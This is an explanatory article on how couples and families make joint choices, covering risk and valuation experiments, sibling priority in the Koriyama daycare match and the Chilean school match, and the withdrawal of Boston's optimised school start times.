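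Couples can also make deals with each other. If they agree to share whatever they win, their options are not quite the same as when each partner chose alone. But sharing makes a gamble easier to bear, so it should have made couples more willing to take risks.

If blame is the right explanation, a reductionist can count it as part of the outcome. Each partner wants the gamble, but neither wants "the gamble, after I talked you into it". The couple's choice then follows from the partners' preferences, but the separate interviews did not elicit the relevant ones. The reversals are good evidence that partners' separate answers do not determine what they choose together, but much weaker evidence that the couple has an irreducible preference.

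### Couples in other countries

Couples are not always more cautious together. In *Household decision making and the influence of spouses' income*, Carlsson, Martinsson and colleagues (2009) visited a random sample of households in Guizhou, a poor province in southwest China, and studied 117 married couples. Each partner, and then the couple, made ten choices between a safer lottery that paid 20 or 16 yuan and a riskier one that paid 38.5 or 1 yuan. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, so people who switched to the riskier lottery later were more cautious. Participants won the equivalent of three days' pay on average.

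On average, couples were about as cautious together as husbands and wives were alone. In 74 of the 96 households that gave consistent answers throughout, the number of safe choices the couple made together was within the range set by the partners' individual choices. The other 22 couples fell outside that range, which would not have happened if couples simply compromised.

Each of those 22 couples must have gone against a shared preference at least once. Suppose the husband takes the safer lottery four times, the wife six times and the couple eight times. In the seventh and eighth choices, both partners choose the riskier lottery alone but the safer one together. Mistakes may again explain some of this, since about a tenth of all sets of answers were inconsistent.

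Couples' joint choices in Guizhou were usually closer to the husband's individual choices than to the wife's. Wives had more influence if they contributed more of the household's income, had more schooling than their husbands or belonged to the Communist Party. This fits a collective model in which the weight on each partner's preferences depends on that partner's position.

Carlsson and colleagues also describe an experiment by de Palma, Picard and Ziegelmeyer, in which 22 couples in Germany tended to be less cautious together than apart. The sample is small, but Munro lists a study of 100 student couples in China with the same result. In Peru, by contrast, the joint choices of 287 couples reflected those of the more cautious partner. The shift in Norfolk therefore does not hold for couples in general.

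Couples' joint decisions about time also sometimes fall outside the range of the partners' individual choices. Munro describes an experiment in which 64 Paris couples chose between earlier and later payments. Couples were generally more patient than individuals, and only 52% made joint choices that were about as patient as one partner's or between the two. The share was 81% among 164 couples in rural China.

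Even when a couple's joint choice matches what one partner chose alone, it may not reveal a fixed weight on each partner's preferences. Munro reports that when British couples chose between household goods and vouchers for outings, the partner who lost one dispute was more likely to win the next, so the same couple could settle two identical disputes in opposite ways.

### Whose winnings count?

When couples decide together, they treat money largely as shared. Munro and colleagues estimate that men choosing alone valued their partner's winnings 15% to 20% less than their own, while women valued the two about equally. In joint choices, neither partner's winnings counted for more.

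One question also gives a clear example of a coupled preference, in which the value of one partner's win depended on whether the other won too. The first lottery always paid £20 to exactly one partner, with equal chances for each. The second had a 60% chance of paying £20 to both and a 40% chance of paying nothing. The second was better for each partner considered separately, because it raised their chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Yet 71% of the individuals who faced this question, and 88% of the couples, preferred the first, which guaranteed the household £20.

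Zheng, Couprie and Hopfensitz (2022), in *Collective risk taking by couples*, found something similar with 101 French couples. One option paid both partners the same amount, either 150 or 350 units each. The other guaranteed the household 500 units, but chance decided the split. About 79% of couples chose the guaranteed total, although in most versions it exposed each partner to more risk. If each partner's utility depended only on their own winnings, two cautious partners should have chosen the equal payments in those versions. A weighted sum of the partners' utilities can explain the choice only if those utilities depend on what the household receives.

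Couples were less willing to reduce their household's risk when one partner had to carry all the risk that remained. In one comparison, the number choosing the option that was safer for the household fell from 82 to 58 when it protected one partner completely and left the other exposed. A model based only on the household's total would not account for this drop.

### Asking one partner about food

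Surveys that put a price on things like cleaner water often interview one adult and treat the answers as the household's. *Household versus individual valuation* (Bateman and Munro, 2006) tested this practice with 121 couples. Bateman and Munro interviewed 70 couples together and one randomly chosen partner from each of the other 51 (28 women and 23 men). Participants said whether they would accept a higher weekly food bill in return for less fat or fewer positive tests for pesticide residues.

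The table gives estimated willingness to pay, in pounds per week per percentage point of improvement, and what three rules would predict for couples.

| | Pesticide residues | Fat |
|---|---|---|
| Women alone | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Men alone | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Couples together | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Minimum of the partners' figures | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Sum of the partners' figures | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Average of the partners' figures | 0.30 | 0.33 |

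If either partner can veto a purchase, the couple will pay only the lower of the two partners' amounts. If both benefit from the same safer food, it may be worth the sum of what each would pay. If the couple's figure is the average of the partners' figures, interviewing one partner at random from each household will give the correct answer across many households. Under income pooling, all three groups should give the same figure, because the money comes out of the same budget whoever answers.

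None of these hypotheses fit the results for both goods. The minimum was compatible with the results for fat but not for pesticides, and the data counted against equality, the sum and the average for both. Some of the rejections were weak, including those of the sum for pesticides and the average for fat, which were significant only at the 10% level.

The couples' figure was the highest of the three for pesticides and the lowest for fat, but in each case it was statistically indistinguishable from that of one sex. Bateman and Munro interviewed people alone in some households and as couples in others, so the study can't show that any particular couple went against both partners' individual preferences. The choices were also hypothetical, unlike those in the lottery experiment.

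Joint interviews aren't necessarily a better guide than separate ones to what a household will do. Bateman and Munro point out that couples leave many decisions to one partner, whose own answers may then be the ones that matter. But when Bateman and Munro accounted for which partner usually decided what food to buy, the differences between separate and joint answers shrank but did not disappear.

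## What do school and daycare places for siblings show?

School and daycare systems often collect preferences from thousands of families at once, usually through a ranked list for each child. Separate lists can miss what a family wants, because a parent with two children applying in the same year cares about the pair of places. Some cities and countries have changed their forms and rules to account for this. Their records show how much families will give up to keep siblings together, and who loses a place when the rules favor siblings.

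### How a centralised match works

State schools generally can't raise their prices when too many people apply, so something else has to decide who gets in. In a centralised system, each student ranks schools, and each school has a priority order over students, which may depend on distance, test scores or whether a sibling already attends. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, call an assignment stable if it meets three conditions:

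- No student would rather have no place than the one they got.
- No student prefers a school that still has an empty place.
- No student prefers a school that admitted someone with lower priority.

The standard way to find a stable assignment is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962:

1. Every student applies to their first choice.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
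3. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding, and may drop someone it had kept.
4. When no rejected student has anywhere left to apply, the provisional places become final.

The same procedure can match doctors to hospitals. Suppose two hospitals have one job each. Ana will work only at hospital 1 and Ben only at hospital 2. Carla would take either job but prefers hospital 1. Hospital 1 prefers Ana to Carla, and hospital 2 prefers Carla to Ben. Ana and Carla apply to hospital 1, which keeps Ana, and Ben applies to hospital 2. Carla then applies to hospital 2, which drops Ben and takes her. The match is stable because the only job Ben wants is held by someone the hospital prefers to him.

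Deferred acceptance works because a hospital only replaces a doctor with one it prefers, so a doctor it has rejected never has reason to apply there again. Students who apply to schools this way also can't gain by misreporting their preferences, a property called strategy-proofness.

### How one couple can make stability impossible

Now suppose Ana and Ben are a couple and will take the two jobs only together. When hospital 2 drops Ben, Ana gives up her job too. Hospital 1 now has a vacancy, although it has already rejected Carla. If Carla moves there, she leaves hospital 2 empty, so the couple can apply again. Hospital 1 then replaces Carla with Ana, and hospital 2 hires Ben. When Carla applies to hospital 2, it drops Ben again and the cycle repeats.

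No other procedure would solve the problem, because every possible outcome is unstable.

| Ana and Ben | Carla | Why the outcome is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals 1 and 2 | No job | Carla wants hospital 2, which prefers her to Ben |
| No jobs | Hospital 1 | The couple want both jobs, hospital 1 prefers Ana to Carla, and hospital 2 is empty |
| No jobs | Hospital 2 | Carla prefers hospital 1, which is empty |
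| No jobs | No job | Carla would take either of the empty jobs |

Giving a job to only one member of the couple would also fail, because the couple would turn it down.

*Fairness and Non-wastefulness in Matching with Siblings and Initial Enrollments* (Aziz, Csáji and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible complaints into two kinds. An outcome is unfair if someone could improve their position by displacing a person with a weaker claim, and wasteful if someone could improve it without displacing anyone. In the table, both outcomes that give hospital 1 to Ana or Carla are unfair and both that leave it empty are wasteful, so the designer of this match has to accept one problem or the other.

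Alvin Roth showed in 1984 that couples can make a stable match impossible. Aziz and colleagues also review proofs that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even if every hospital has only one job, so no known method is fast in every large case. Their own remedy for daycares relies on some children already having places. A family higher on a common list can displace one lower down, and the displaced family returns to its original places where possible. A match that is fair in this weaker sense and wastes nothing always exists, although it too can be hard to compute.

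### Why large matches usually succeed

The match that assigns new US doctors to training jobs lets couples rank pairs of jobs. In 1999, Roth and Elliott Peranson reported that stable outcomes were common in practice, despite the theoretical difficulties.

The size of the market helps to explain this. In a large market, a doctor displaced by a couple will probably find a vacancy elsewhere before the chain of rejections gets back to the couple. With only three doctors and two jobs, the chain can only lead back to the couple. *Stable Matching with Contingent Priorities* (Rios, Bobbio and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main results, which are that stable matches exist with high probability in large markets if the number of couples grows more slowly than the market. If couples remain a fixed share of the market, a stable match may not exist, however large the market gets.

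Siblings are more likely to make up a fixed share of applicants. In Koriyama, the Japanese city from the first section, 128 of the 1,273 households in the 2025 study sample applied for two children at once. Kuno and colleagues therefore rely on a separate result for siblings, that a stable matching is highly likely in large markets when daycares rank children in similar ways, as in Koriyama, where every daycare uses the same priority score.

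Stability is also guaranteed if couples' preferences are "weakly responsive", roughly meaning that a better job for one partner always makes the couple better off if the other's job stays the same. But this condition rules out much of what makes joint preferences important. The family's preferences in the earlier two-school example don't meet it, because moving one child from B to the better school A made the family worse off if the other child stayed at B. Changing the number of places slightly can restore stability without restricting preferences, though this may be easier for a hospital than for a daycare with limited rooms and staff.

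### What parents can say on Koriyama's form

Koriyama, a city of about 328,000 people, had 90 licensed daycares in 2025, and 1,422 children applied for places that year. Fees depend mainly on household income, so a popular daycare can't charge more. Parents rank up to ten daycares for each child. If they apply for more than one child, they also state whether all the children who get places must go to the same daycare, and whether the family will accept places for only some of them.

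The table shows how many children in simultaneous applications came from households that chose each combination. It also shows how the assignment system ranks the outcomes for two children who both list daycare A first and B second.

| Same daycare required | All children or none | Share of children | Acceptable outcomes, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 54.2% | AA, BB |
| Yes | No | 19.1% | AA, BB, one child at A, one child at B |
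| No | Yes | 10.5% | AA, BB, AB, BA |
| No | No | 16.2% | AA, BB, AB, BA, one child at A, one child at B |

Of these children, 73.3% came from households that required a shared daycare. On the form, that means the family would rather get no new places than send the children to different daycares. Families with one child already in daycare showed a similar preference. Among children applying from these families, 94.3% listed their sibling's daycare first, and 63.0% listed nothing else.

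A family that accepts a split assignment can state a preference between AB and BB only in the free-text box. If it writes nothing there, the system gives priority to placing as many children as possible, then to placing them together, and only then to how high the daycares are on their lists. It would therefore place both children at their tenth choice rather than one at their first choice and the other at their second. In the two-school example, the family preferred a split to BB when the bonus for sharing a school was only 0.5, and no combination of the standard answers would convey that preference.

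The conditions also apply equally to every pair of daycares, though a parent might accept two on the same street but not two on opposite sides of the city. Parents can explain such details in the same box, but only two of the 128 households did. The standard answers may have suited almost everyone, or some parents may not have realised that the box could help, since the city's materials for applicants don't explain in detail how the city uses the answers.

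### What a split costs

In Kuno and colleagues' model, the utility of sending one child to daycare d and the other to daycare e is

U(d, e) = v₁(d) + v₂(e) − κ × distance(d, e) − Γ × split(d, e) + ε

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of the two children's places before accounting for travel. They depend on the daycare, the child's age, the mother's employment and whether a parent is on leave. Distance is the length of the shorter route from home through both daycares, and κ is the value lost per kilometre. The split term equals 1 if the children attend different daycares and 0 if they don't, so Γ is the fixed loss in value from separating them. ε covers anything else that makes a combination attractive to the family.

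Like Γ, travel is an interaction term, because a second daycare adds little to the journey if it is next door to the first.

The city's records contain families' forms and placements but not their utilities. To estimate these, Kuno and colleagues assume that the final match was stable given what families truly wanted. If a daycare filled its places for an age group, its cutoff for that group is the lowest priority score it admitted. A family could have had any combination of daycares for which its children's scores met the cutoffs. If the match was stable, the family got its favourite combination from that set, so the researchers can treat the placement as a choice.

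But siblings may share a daycare because their parents want them together or because the parents like that daycare for each child. To help tell these explanations apart, the researchers also use the children's ranked lists and the parents' answers about splitting siblings up.

They estimate that κ is 0.981 and Γ is 4.526. Dividing Γ by κ gives 4.61 km, so a split is as bad as 4.61 km of additional commuting, on top of any distance it adds to the commute. This is about twice the average commute of 2.27 km. The figure is for a household in which the mother has no job and neither parent is on leave, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it differs for other households. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 7 km if κ is taken as exact.

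Kuno and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty of having siblings at different daycares comes from coordination. Japanese daycares expect parents to attend events and keep daily diaries, and each has its own schedule and requirements. A parent in another city, Kawasaki, complained that her children's two daycares required different supplies and communicated with parents in different ways.

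The estimate may be too high because the system always favours a shared daycare. If a family prefers AB to BB but the system gives it BB, a researcher who assumes that the family got its favourite available combination will overestimate its dislike of splits. Using different parts of the information on the forms changes Γ very little, from 4.33 to 4.56, but every version relies on this assumption.

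### Why separate scores make distance look unimportant

Suppose three daycares are equally good. One is 1 km from home and has room only for the older child. Another is 1 km further along the same road and has room only for the younger. The third is 6 km from home and has room for both. Using the two nearby daycares means 2 km of travel, and the family dislikes splitting the children as much as another 4.61 km of travel, which makes the total equivalent to 6.61 km. The family therefore chooses the daycare 6 km away.

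These parents send both children 6 km away, although there were places 1 km and 2 km from home, because they mind separating their children more than they mind the travel. An analyst who treats each child as a separate household would likely conclude that the parents don't mind travelling.

Kuno and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated a model that left out the link between siblings. The estimated weight on distance fell from 0.981 to 0.817, or about 17%. Leaving out an interaction term can therefore also distort estimates of preferences that belong to each child separately. A city that used the lower figure to decide where to build daycares would underestimate how much every family values having one nearby.

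### Who gained from sibling priority

Koriyama used to give no extra priority to siblings who applied together. Most of their parents refused to split them between daycares, so these children often needed two places at the same one. In 2022, 45% of them got a place, compared with 68% of children without siblings. The gap was smaller in 2023, when the rates were 69% and 77%.

For places starting in 2024, the city gave 160 extra points to siblings applying together, or 200 if at least two were the same age. It also raised the bonus for children with a sibling already enrolled from 25 points to 160. A child whose parents both had full-time jobs, with one on leave, typically had 430 points without a sibling and about 600 with one. A score of 430 fell from the 57th percentile of households to the 39th.

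Kuno and colleagues applied the old sibling rules to the 2025 applications and compared the result with the actual placements. The table gives the average change per household, in kilometre equivalents, under their main model and the model that treats children separately.

| Household | Number | Change, joint model | Change, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two children applying together | 128 | +1.214 | +0.883 |
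| One applying, sibling already enrolled | 211 | −0.147 | −0.082 |
| One child, no sibling | 934 | −0.089 | −0.056 |
| All households | 1,273 | +0.032 | +0.034 |

The average gain across all households was equivalent to only 32 metres of commuting. Families applying for two children gained about 155 km in total, while single-child families lost about 83 km and families with a child already enrolled lost about 31 km. Seventeen single-child families lost a place, which left them worse off by 2.889 km on average, and eight gained one. Families with a child already enrolled were worse off on average even though they received more points, perhaps because they no longer had an advantage over siblings applying together.

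The separate model estimates a gain of 0.883 km for families applying for two children, about 27% below the joint model's estimate. This is partly because a refusal to split siblings can look like a lack of interest in daycare in the separate model. The two models' averages for the whole city are almost the same, so relying on the separate model would mislead the city mostly about who benefits.

Most of the gain for families applying for two children, 1.130 km, came from the value of the places themselves, and only 0.039 km came from fewer splits. Before the reform, these families were already avoiding splits by accepting less suitable daycares or going without, so a city that only counted separated siblings would have missed most of the problem.

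Larger bonuses would have increased the average gain but left more single-child families without a place. In the simulations, bonuses of 345 points for siblings applying together and 370 for children with a sibling already enrolled gave the best result. They raised the share of simultaneous applicants placed together from 76.6% under the 160-point rule to 85.2%. The share of single-child applicants who got a place was 78.5% under the old rules, 77.1% under the 160-point rule and 75.6% with the larger bonuses.

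"Best" here means the highest average when a kilometre counts equally for every household. This is a choice of weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A city that gave more weight to single-child families would choose smaller bonuses. England had a similar dispute in 2013, when the national admissions watchdog warned that putting siblings first could disadvantage first-born children.

### What the simulation holds fixed

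The simulation assumes that parents would have filled in the same forms under the old rules. But with little chance of getting two places at the same daycare, some parents might have accepted different daycares for their children or left popular ones off their lists. Single-child families might have listed popular daycares more often when they faced less competition from siblings. These differences could make the reform's true effects larger or smaller than the simulated ones.

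Koriyama's system isn't guaranteed to be strategy-proof, so parents may sometimes benefit from misreporting their preferences. Kuno and colleagues argue that parents would struggle to do this because the city publishes little about how it uses the forms and gives only rough information about vacancies. That is a good reason to doubt that many parents game the system, but some may still leave out a daycare they expect to be full.

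The results after the reform don't establish whether it helped siblings get places together. Among children in simultaneous applications, 62% got places together in 2023, 59% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. The new points took effect in 2024, but there were about a fifth fewer vacancies that year than in 2023, and the city introduced new assignment software in 2025. Two of the study's three authors work for CyberAgent, which supplies the software, and the city chose the 160-point bonus from options that the researchers had simulated.

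### How Chile places siblings together

Chile's national admissions system covers every grade from pre-kindergarten to the end of secondary school. *School Choice in Chile* (Correa, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the system's design and its results in 2018, when 274,990 students applied to 6,421 schools in the main round.

The system runs deferred acceptance one grade at a time, starting with the oldest students. Three features help siblings who apply together:

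- Once an older child gets a place, younger siblings have priority at that school.
- Siblings share a lottery number at each school for breaking ties with other families.
- Parents can submit a family application, which moves the older child's school to the top of the younger children's lists.

Correa and colleagues illustrate the last two features with an example that leaves out sibling priority. Two schools each have one place in each of two grades, and everyone prefers the same school. An older and a younger sibling each compete with one other student. With separate lottery numbers, each sibling has an even chance of getting into the preferred school, so they end up together half the time. With a shared number, the family comes first, second or last among the three families. Both children get into the preferred school if the family comes first and both go to the other school if it comes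 last, so they are separated only if it comes second. With a family application, if the older child gets the less popular school, the younger one asks to go there too and is sure to get in.

| Lottery numbers | Family application | Chance of being together in the example | Families placed together in national simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | No | 1/2 | 53% |
| Shared | No | 2/3 | 57% |
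| Separate | Yes | 3/4 | 62% |
| Shared | Yes | 5/6 | 66% |

In the actual 2018 round, parents submitted 10,301 family applications. All the siblings got places at the same school in 65.3% of them, and some but not all did in another 3%. Some siblings couldn't have been placed together because they had applied to different schools, or because a school was single-sex or didn't offer both grades. The 65.3% isn't directly comparable with Koriyama's figure, since the two systems have different applicants and vacancies, and some of Koriyama's families hadn't asked for a shared daycare.

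Placing the older child first can still produce the mistake from the two-school example. Suppose school A has a place in the older child's grade but none in the younger child's, and school B has room for both. The older child gets A. The family application keeps A at the top of the younger child's list, but that grade is full, so the younger child goes to B. The siblings end up at different schools when both could have gone to B.

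Parents who knew that A was full could get BB by ranking B first for the older child, but they would have to misreport their preference for that child to get what they want for both. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez, 2026) confirms that the family application isn't strategy-proof. It therefore works best for parents who can predict where there will be vacancies.

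Rios and colleagues propose letting sibling priority work in both directions, so that a younger child's place can also help an older one. In their strongest version, a child whose sibling has earned a place at a school can displace any student with no sibling there. With Chilean data, this version placed more siblings together than the current system and gave more students their first choice, but it may not always have a stable match. A softer version always has one but improves little on the current system.

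They also kept the ordinary priorities and chose, from all the stable assignments, the one that placed the most siblings together. This assignment was almost identical to the usual one. To keep many more siblings together, Chile's system would therefore have to give them higher priority for places that other children want.

Chile reserves some of those places for disadvantaged students, who have priority for up to 15% of places at oversubscribed schools. Siblings come first even for these places. Doğan and colleagues explain that the system considers siblings from better-off families for regular places first, but if those run out, they can take reserved places ahead of disadvantaged students who have no sibling at the school.

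## Why did Boston families reject an optimised school timetable?

A parent with children at two schools has to get both of them there on the same morning, so the combination of start times can matter to a family, just as the combination of school places can. In December 2017, Boston published a new timetable for nearly the whole city, designed with optimisation software, and withdrew it 15 days later. The software did not account for families with children at two schools, but that omission may not have caused the failure.

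### What Boston wanted to change

American school districts often stagger start times so that one bus can serve two or three schools each morning. Boston's timetable dated from 1990, when the district gave each school a start time of 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. Schools were supposed to rotate through these times every five years, but the district never enforced the rule.

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that by 2017, 74% of Boston high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that teenagers start no earlier than 8:30. A third of elementary students finished after 4:00, so some went home in the dark in winter. High school students from poorer families tended to start earlier.

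The three researchers worked at MIT and had won the district's competition to improve its bus routes. Their routes took 50 buses off the road in the fall of 2017 and saved almost $5 million a year. The district also used their methods to choose new start times.

### What the district asked parents

In the fall of 2016, the district began surveying parents and staff, and received more than 10,000 responses. According to slides from Boston Public Schools, the parents' responses covered about 7,500 students. Respondents rated every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale of 1 to 7.

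Bertsimas and colleagues mention no questions about work, childcare or siblings in their description of the survey. They note that it was unclear from the responses whether different working hours explained why richer and poorer households wanted different times for their younger children. Parents raised these concerns in community meetings. One complained that a 9:30 start was "inconvenient for working parents" and that the late finish ruled out swimming lessons.

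The researchers rescaled each person's scores so that their favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0. This stopped people who gave generally high or low scores from distorting the average. But it also removed differences in how much people cared, so a parent who would lose a job over a 7:15 start counted the same as one who would rather sleep in.

Most people preferred start times between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within a single school. Raising average satisfaction by one point could require dozens more buses. The district therefore gave up on maximising the survey score and adopted broader goals that had emerged from its consultations:

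- More high school students should start after 8:00.
- Fewer elementary students should finish after 4:00.
- Schools with many special education students should have priority.
- Savings on buses should go back into classrooms.

It also wanted to achieve all of these equitably.

### A cost for each school and each pair of schools

Bertsimas and colleagues expressed these goals as costs. If t(S) is the start time of school S, the software looks for the timetable with the lowest value of

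Total cost = Σ c(S, t(S)) + Σ c(S, t(S), S′, t(S′))

The first sum has one term for each school and the second has one for each pair of schools. A term for one school can penalise a high school for opening at 7:30, or any school for moving far from its current time. A term for a pair depends on the two schools' times together, so it is an interaction term. Each goal has its own set of terms, and the district sets each goal's weight.

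Buses are the main reason for including pairs of schools. If a bus can finish at one school and immediately start a trip for another, that combination of times gets a score of −1, where lower is better. The score rises towards 0 as the bus spends longer waiting or driving empty, and it is 0 if one bus can't make both trips. The total for all the trips to two schools shows roughly how well they can share buses. Another term spreads start times across the morning.

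There are far too many possible timetables to check them all. The software starts with one timetable, picks a few schools at random and finds the best times for them while keeping the other schools' times fixed. It repeats this with other schools until it finds no more improvements, and can then start again from a different timetable.

### Where siblings could have fitted in

Suppose a family has a child at each of two neighbouring schools, and each school could open at 7:30 or 9:30. The parents drive both children and can manage either time, but a two-hour gap would make one parent late for work. If asked to score each time separately, they would give both the same score. Those scores make all four combinations look equally good, although the parents strongly prefer the two in which the schools open together.

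A pair cost could represent this preference. If n families have children at both schools in a pair, and the average burden on each family from a combination of start times is h, the district could add n × h to the cost of that combination. This also works for a family with children at three schools if the parents mind the time between the first and last drop-off, because that time is always half the sum of the three gaps between pairs of start times. If the schools open at 7:30, 8:00 and 9:30, the gaps are 30, 90 and 120 minutes, and half their sum is 120.

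Boston's objective doesn't appear to have included such a cost. Apart from buses, Bertsimas and colleagues' technical appendix lists three uses for pair costs:

- Schools that share sports or clubs may need compatible times.
- Some schools should start or finish at different times, to prevent fights between rival students or crowding on public transport.
- The district may want to reduce differences in satisfaction between groups of schools. Squaring such a difference produces terms that depend on two schools at once.

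The same formula could therefore have covered siblings, but the district would first have needed to find out how much different gaps mattered to families.

A bus can serve two schools only if they open far enough apart for a second trip, but many parents with a child at each would want them to open close together. A timetable that met this preference would have had to give up some of the savings from sharing buses.

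### Approval, protest and withdrawal

On 6 December 2017, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy requiring future timetables to pursue the district's goals. The district published the new times the following evening. They would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate that the plan would also have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms.

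The Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reports that 105 of the 125 schools were to change their times. Seventeen would have opened at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*. The day at the Mendell Elementary School would have ended at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Patrick Banfield, a lawyer with a five-year-old there, told WBUR that he and his wife both worked and that the extra childcare could cost parents thousands of dollars.

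A petition against the new times had more than 4,500 signatures by Sunday and eventually passed 8,000. At a school committee meeting, some 80 people testified against the plan and parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" (The Regulatory Review, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, 2019). Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times on 22 December. He wrote in a letter that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (WBZ NewsRadio, *Boston Public Schools Not Changing School Times*, 2017).

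The committee's vote and the protests may have been consistent. People could support every goal and still reject the timetable that followed from them, like the family in an earlier section that accepted each condition for moving but didn't want to move. Many of the parents who complained to WBUR said they supported later high school starts but didn't see why their own children's schools had to change so much.

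### Did leaving out siblings cause the failure?

Some families objected to the gaps between their children's school start times. The Regulatory Review mentions families with children of different ages who would have spent 90 minutes getting everyone off to school and dealt with up to three bus schedules. It suggests that Boston could have rerun the software with more weight on stability, especially for families with children at different schools.

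Most of the reported complaints, however, were about other things. The parents WBUR quoted talked about work, childcare, medical care, lunch and sports practice, and none objected to a gap between two schools. In WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, a father says that a two o'clock finish for "our one daughter" would have made it very hard for his wife to go back to work. A few interviews can't show how common each complaint was, but they do show that families with one child also had reasons to object.

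These complaints also involve coupled preferences, since the value of a child's timetable depends on a parent's. But the district doesn't set parents' working hours. If those hours are fixed, parents can take them into account when they score a start time, and a cost for each school is enough to represent the result. The software needs pair costs only when a family cares about two times that the district chooses. (Parents scoring a 7:15 start may not have thought about the early finish that came with it, which is a fault in the question but not one that pair costs would fix.)

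The district had also ignored preferences that its survey did pick up. One example is the Henderson School, which teaches children with and without special needs together from kindergarten to twelfth grade. WBUR reports that the school already started at 8:30 and that its community overwhelmingly preferred to start between 8:00 and 8:30, but the plan moved it to 7:15.

The old timetable wasn't necessarily better for siblings. Many high schools opened early and many elementary schools finished late, so some families must already have had long gaps between their children's school days. The reform might have reversed the order of those school days without making the gaps longer. Even so, the reversal could hurt a family that relied on a teenager to look after a younger child in the afternoon.

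### Other explanations for the protest

Families probably rejected the timetable mainly because the changes were so large, which fits both Chang's letter and the complaints from parents who accepted the plan's goals. Families had nine months to prepare. West's *Not So Apolitical, After All* summarises advice from districts that succeeded in changing their start times, including giving plenty of notice and working with community groups to help parents with childcare. More time would have helped parents find childcare, though not necessarily pay for it.

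Boston could have limited the changes without asking families anything more, because the software could already penalise moving a school from its current time. Families had organised their lives around the existing times, so this penalty would have protected many arrangements that the survey missed, including those between siblings. But it would also have preserved more of the old timetable's inequalities.

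The plan would have made start times more equal across racial groups. Under the old timetable, white students were the only racial group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00, with 39% starting then. The plan would have raised that share to about 54% in every major group. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito writes that he had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the changes but became more sympathetic after meeting the MIT researchers. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although only about 15% of families in the city's public schools were white.

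Some protesters may therefore have been defending an advantage. But two civil rights groups, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households had less flexibility to adjust. An equal share of good start times doesn't resolve this objection, because the same early finish can be harder on a parent with fixed shifts than on one who can work from home.

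**Trust.** The consultations hadn't shown families how their own schedules might change. The Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* quotes a local campaign group that was "appalled at the lack of transparency" and criticised the district for relying on an MIT algorithm. Ito thinks more people would have supported the plan if they had understood its aims, but The Regulatory Review says the changes may have been unacceptable to too many families however well the district explained them.

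The survey had already shown that any start time at any school would upset someone, and neither better information about siblings nor a better explanation would have changed that. But disagreement alone doesn't explain why people who had put up with unpopular times for decades protested so strongly in 2017. The most likely reason is that large changes meant a definite loss for many families at once, while the benefits were less certain and spread across the city.

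Accounting for siblings would have improved the software's objective and might have helped some families considerably, but most of the reported objections to Boston's plan would have remained. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the plan failed mainly because the software ignored siblings.

### How San Francisco changed its start times

Two of the MIT researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked on a similar reform in San Francisco. With Zhen Lian, they describe it in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. A 2019 California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. San Francisco had until the fall of 2022 to comply, and its chief of operations contacted Delarue in December 2020.

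UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules* describes a different approach from Boston's. The researchers used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good timetables and put them in a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to add requirements and see which timetables remained. This method, called interactive optimisation, lets people discover what they want by looking at real options, without specifying all their goals in advance.

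The district chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, and saved more than $5 million a year on buses. It also met a preference about pairs of schools by making many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time, so that their teachers could train together.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in the plan | 125, of which 105 would have changed | 133, some of which kept their times |
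| Notice | About nine months | About four months |
| Legal pressure to change | No state deadline | State law |
| Teaching when the district chose the times | In person | Online |
| Result | Withdrawn after 15 days | In use from August 2021 |

San Francisco gave families less notice than Boston but didn't have to withdraw its plan. However, its students were learning at home during the pandemic, so the change disrupted fewer routines, and officials could point to a state law. UVA Darden's account doesn't mention special treatment of siblings at different schools, which suggests a reform can survive without it. The two cities differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the spreadsheet contributed to Boston families' rejection of the timetable.

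### How satisfied were San Francisco's families?

In spring 2022, the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) invited all families and staff at its elementary and K–8 schools (kindergarten to eighth grade) to complete a three-minute survey. It planned to ask which of the three start times they preferred, how well the current times were working and how important start times were when they chose a school (SFUSD, 2022).

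Published figures for the survey's size differ. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* gives a figure of about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS's press release *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) gives nearly 28,000. But Patel's student poster on the results, *Surprise?*, counts 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank. The larger figures are probably the number of people the district invited. The response rate would then be about 23%, which fits Patel's finding that rates at individual schools ranged from under 10% to almost 50%.

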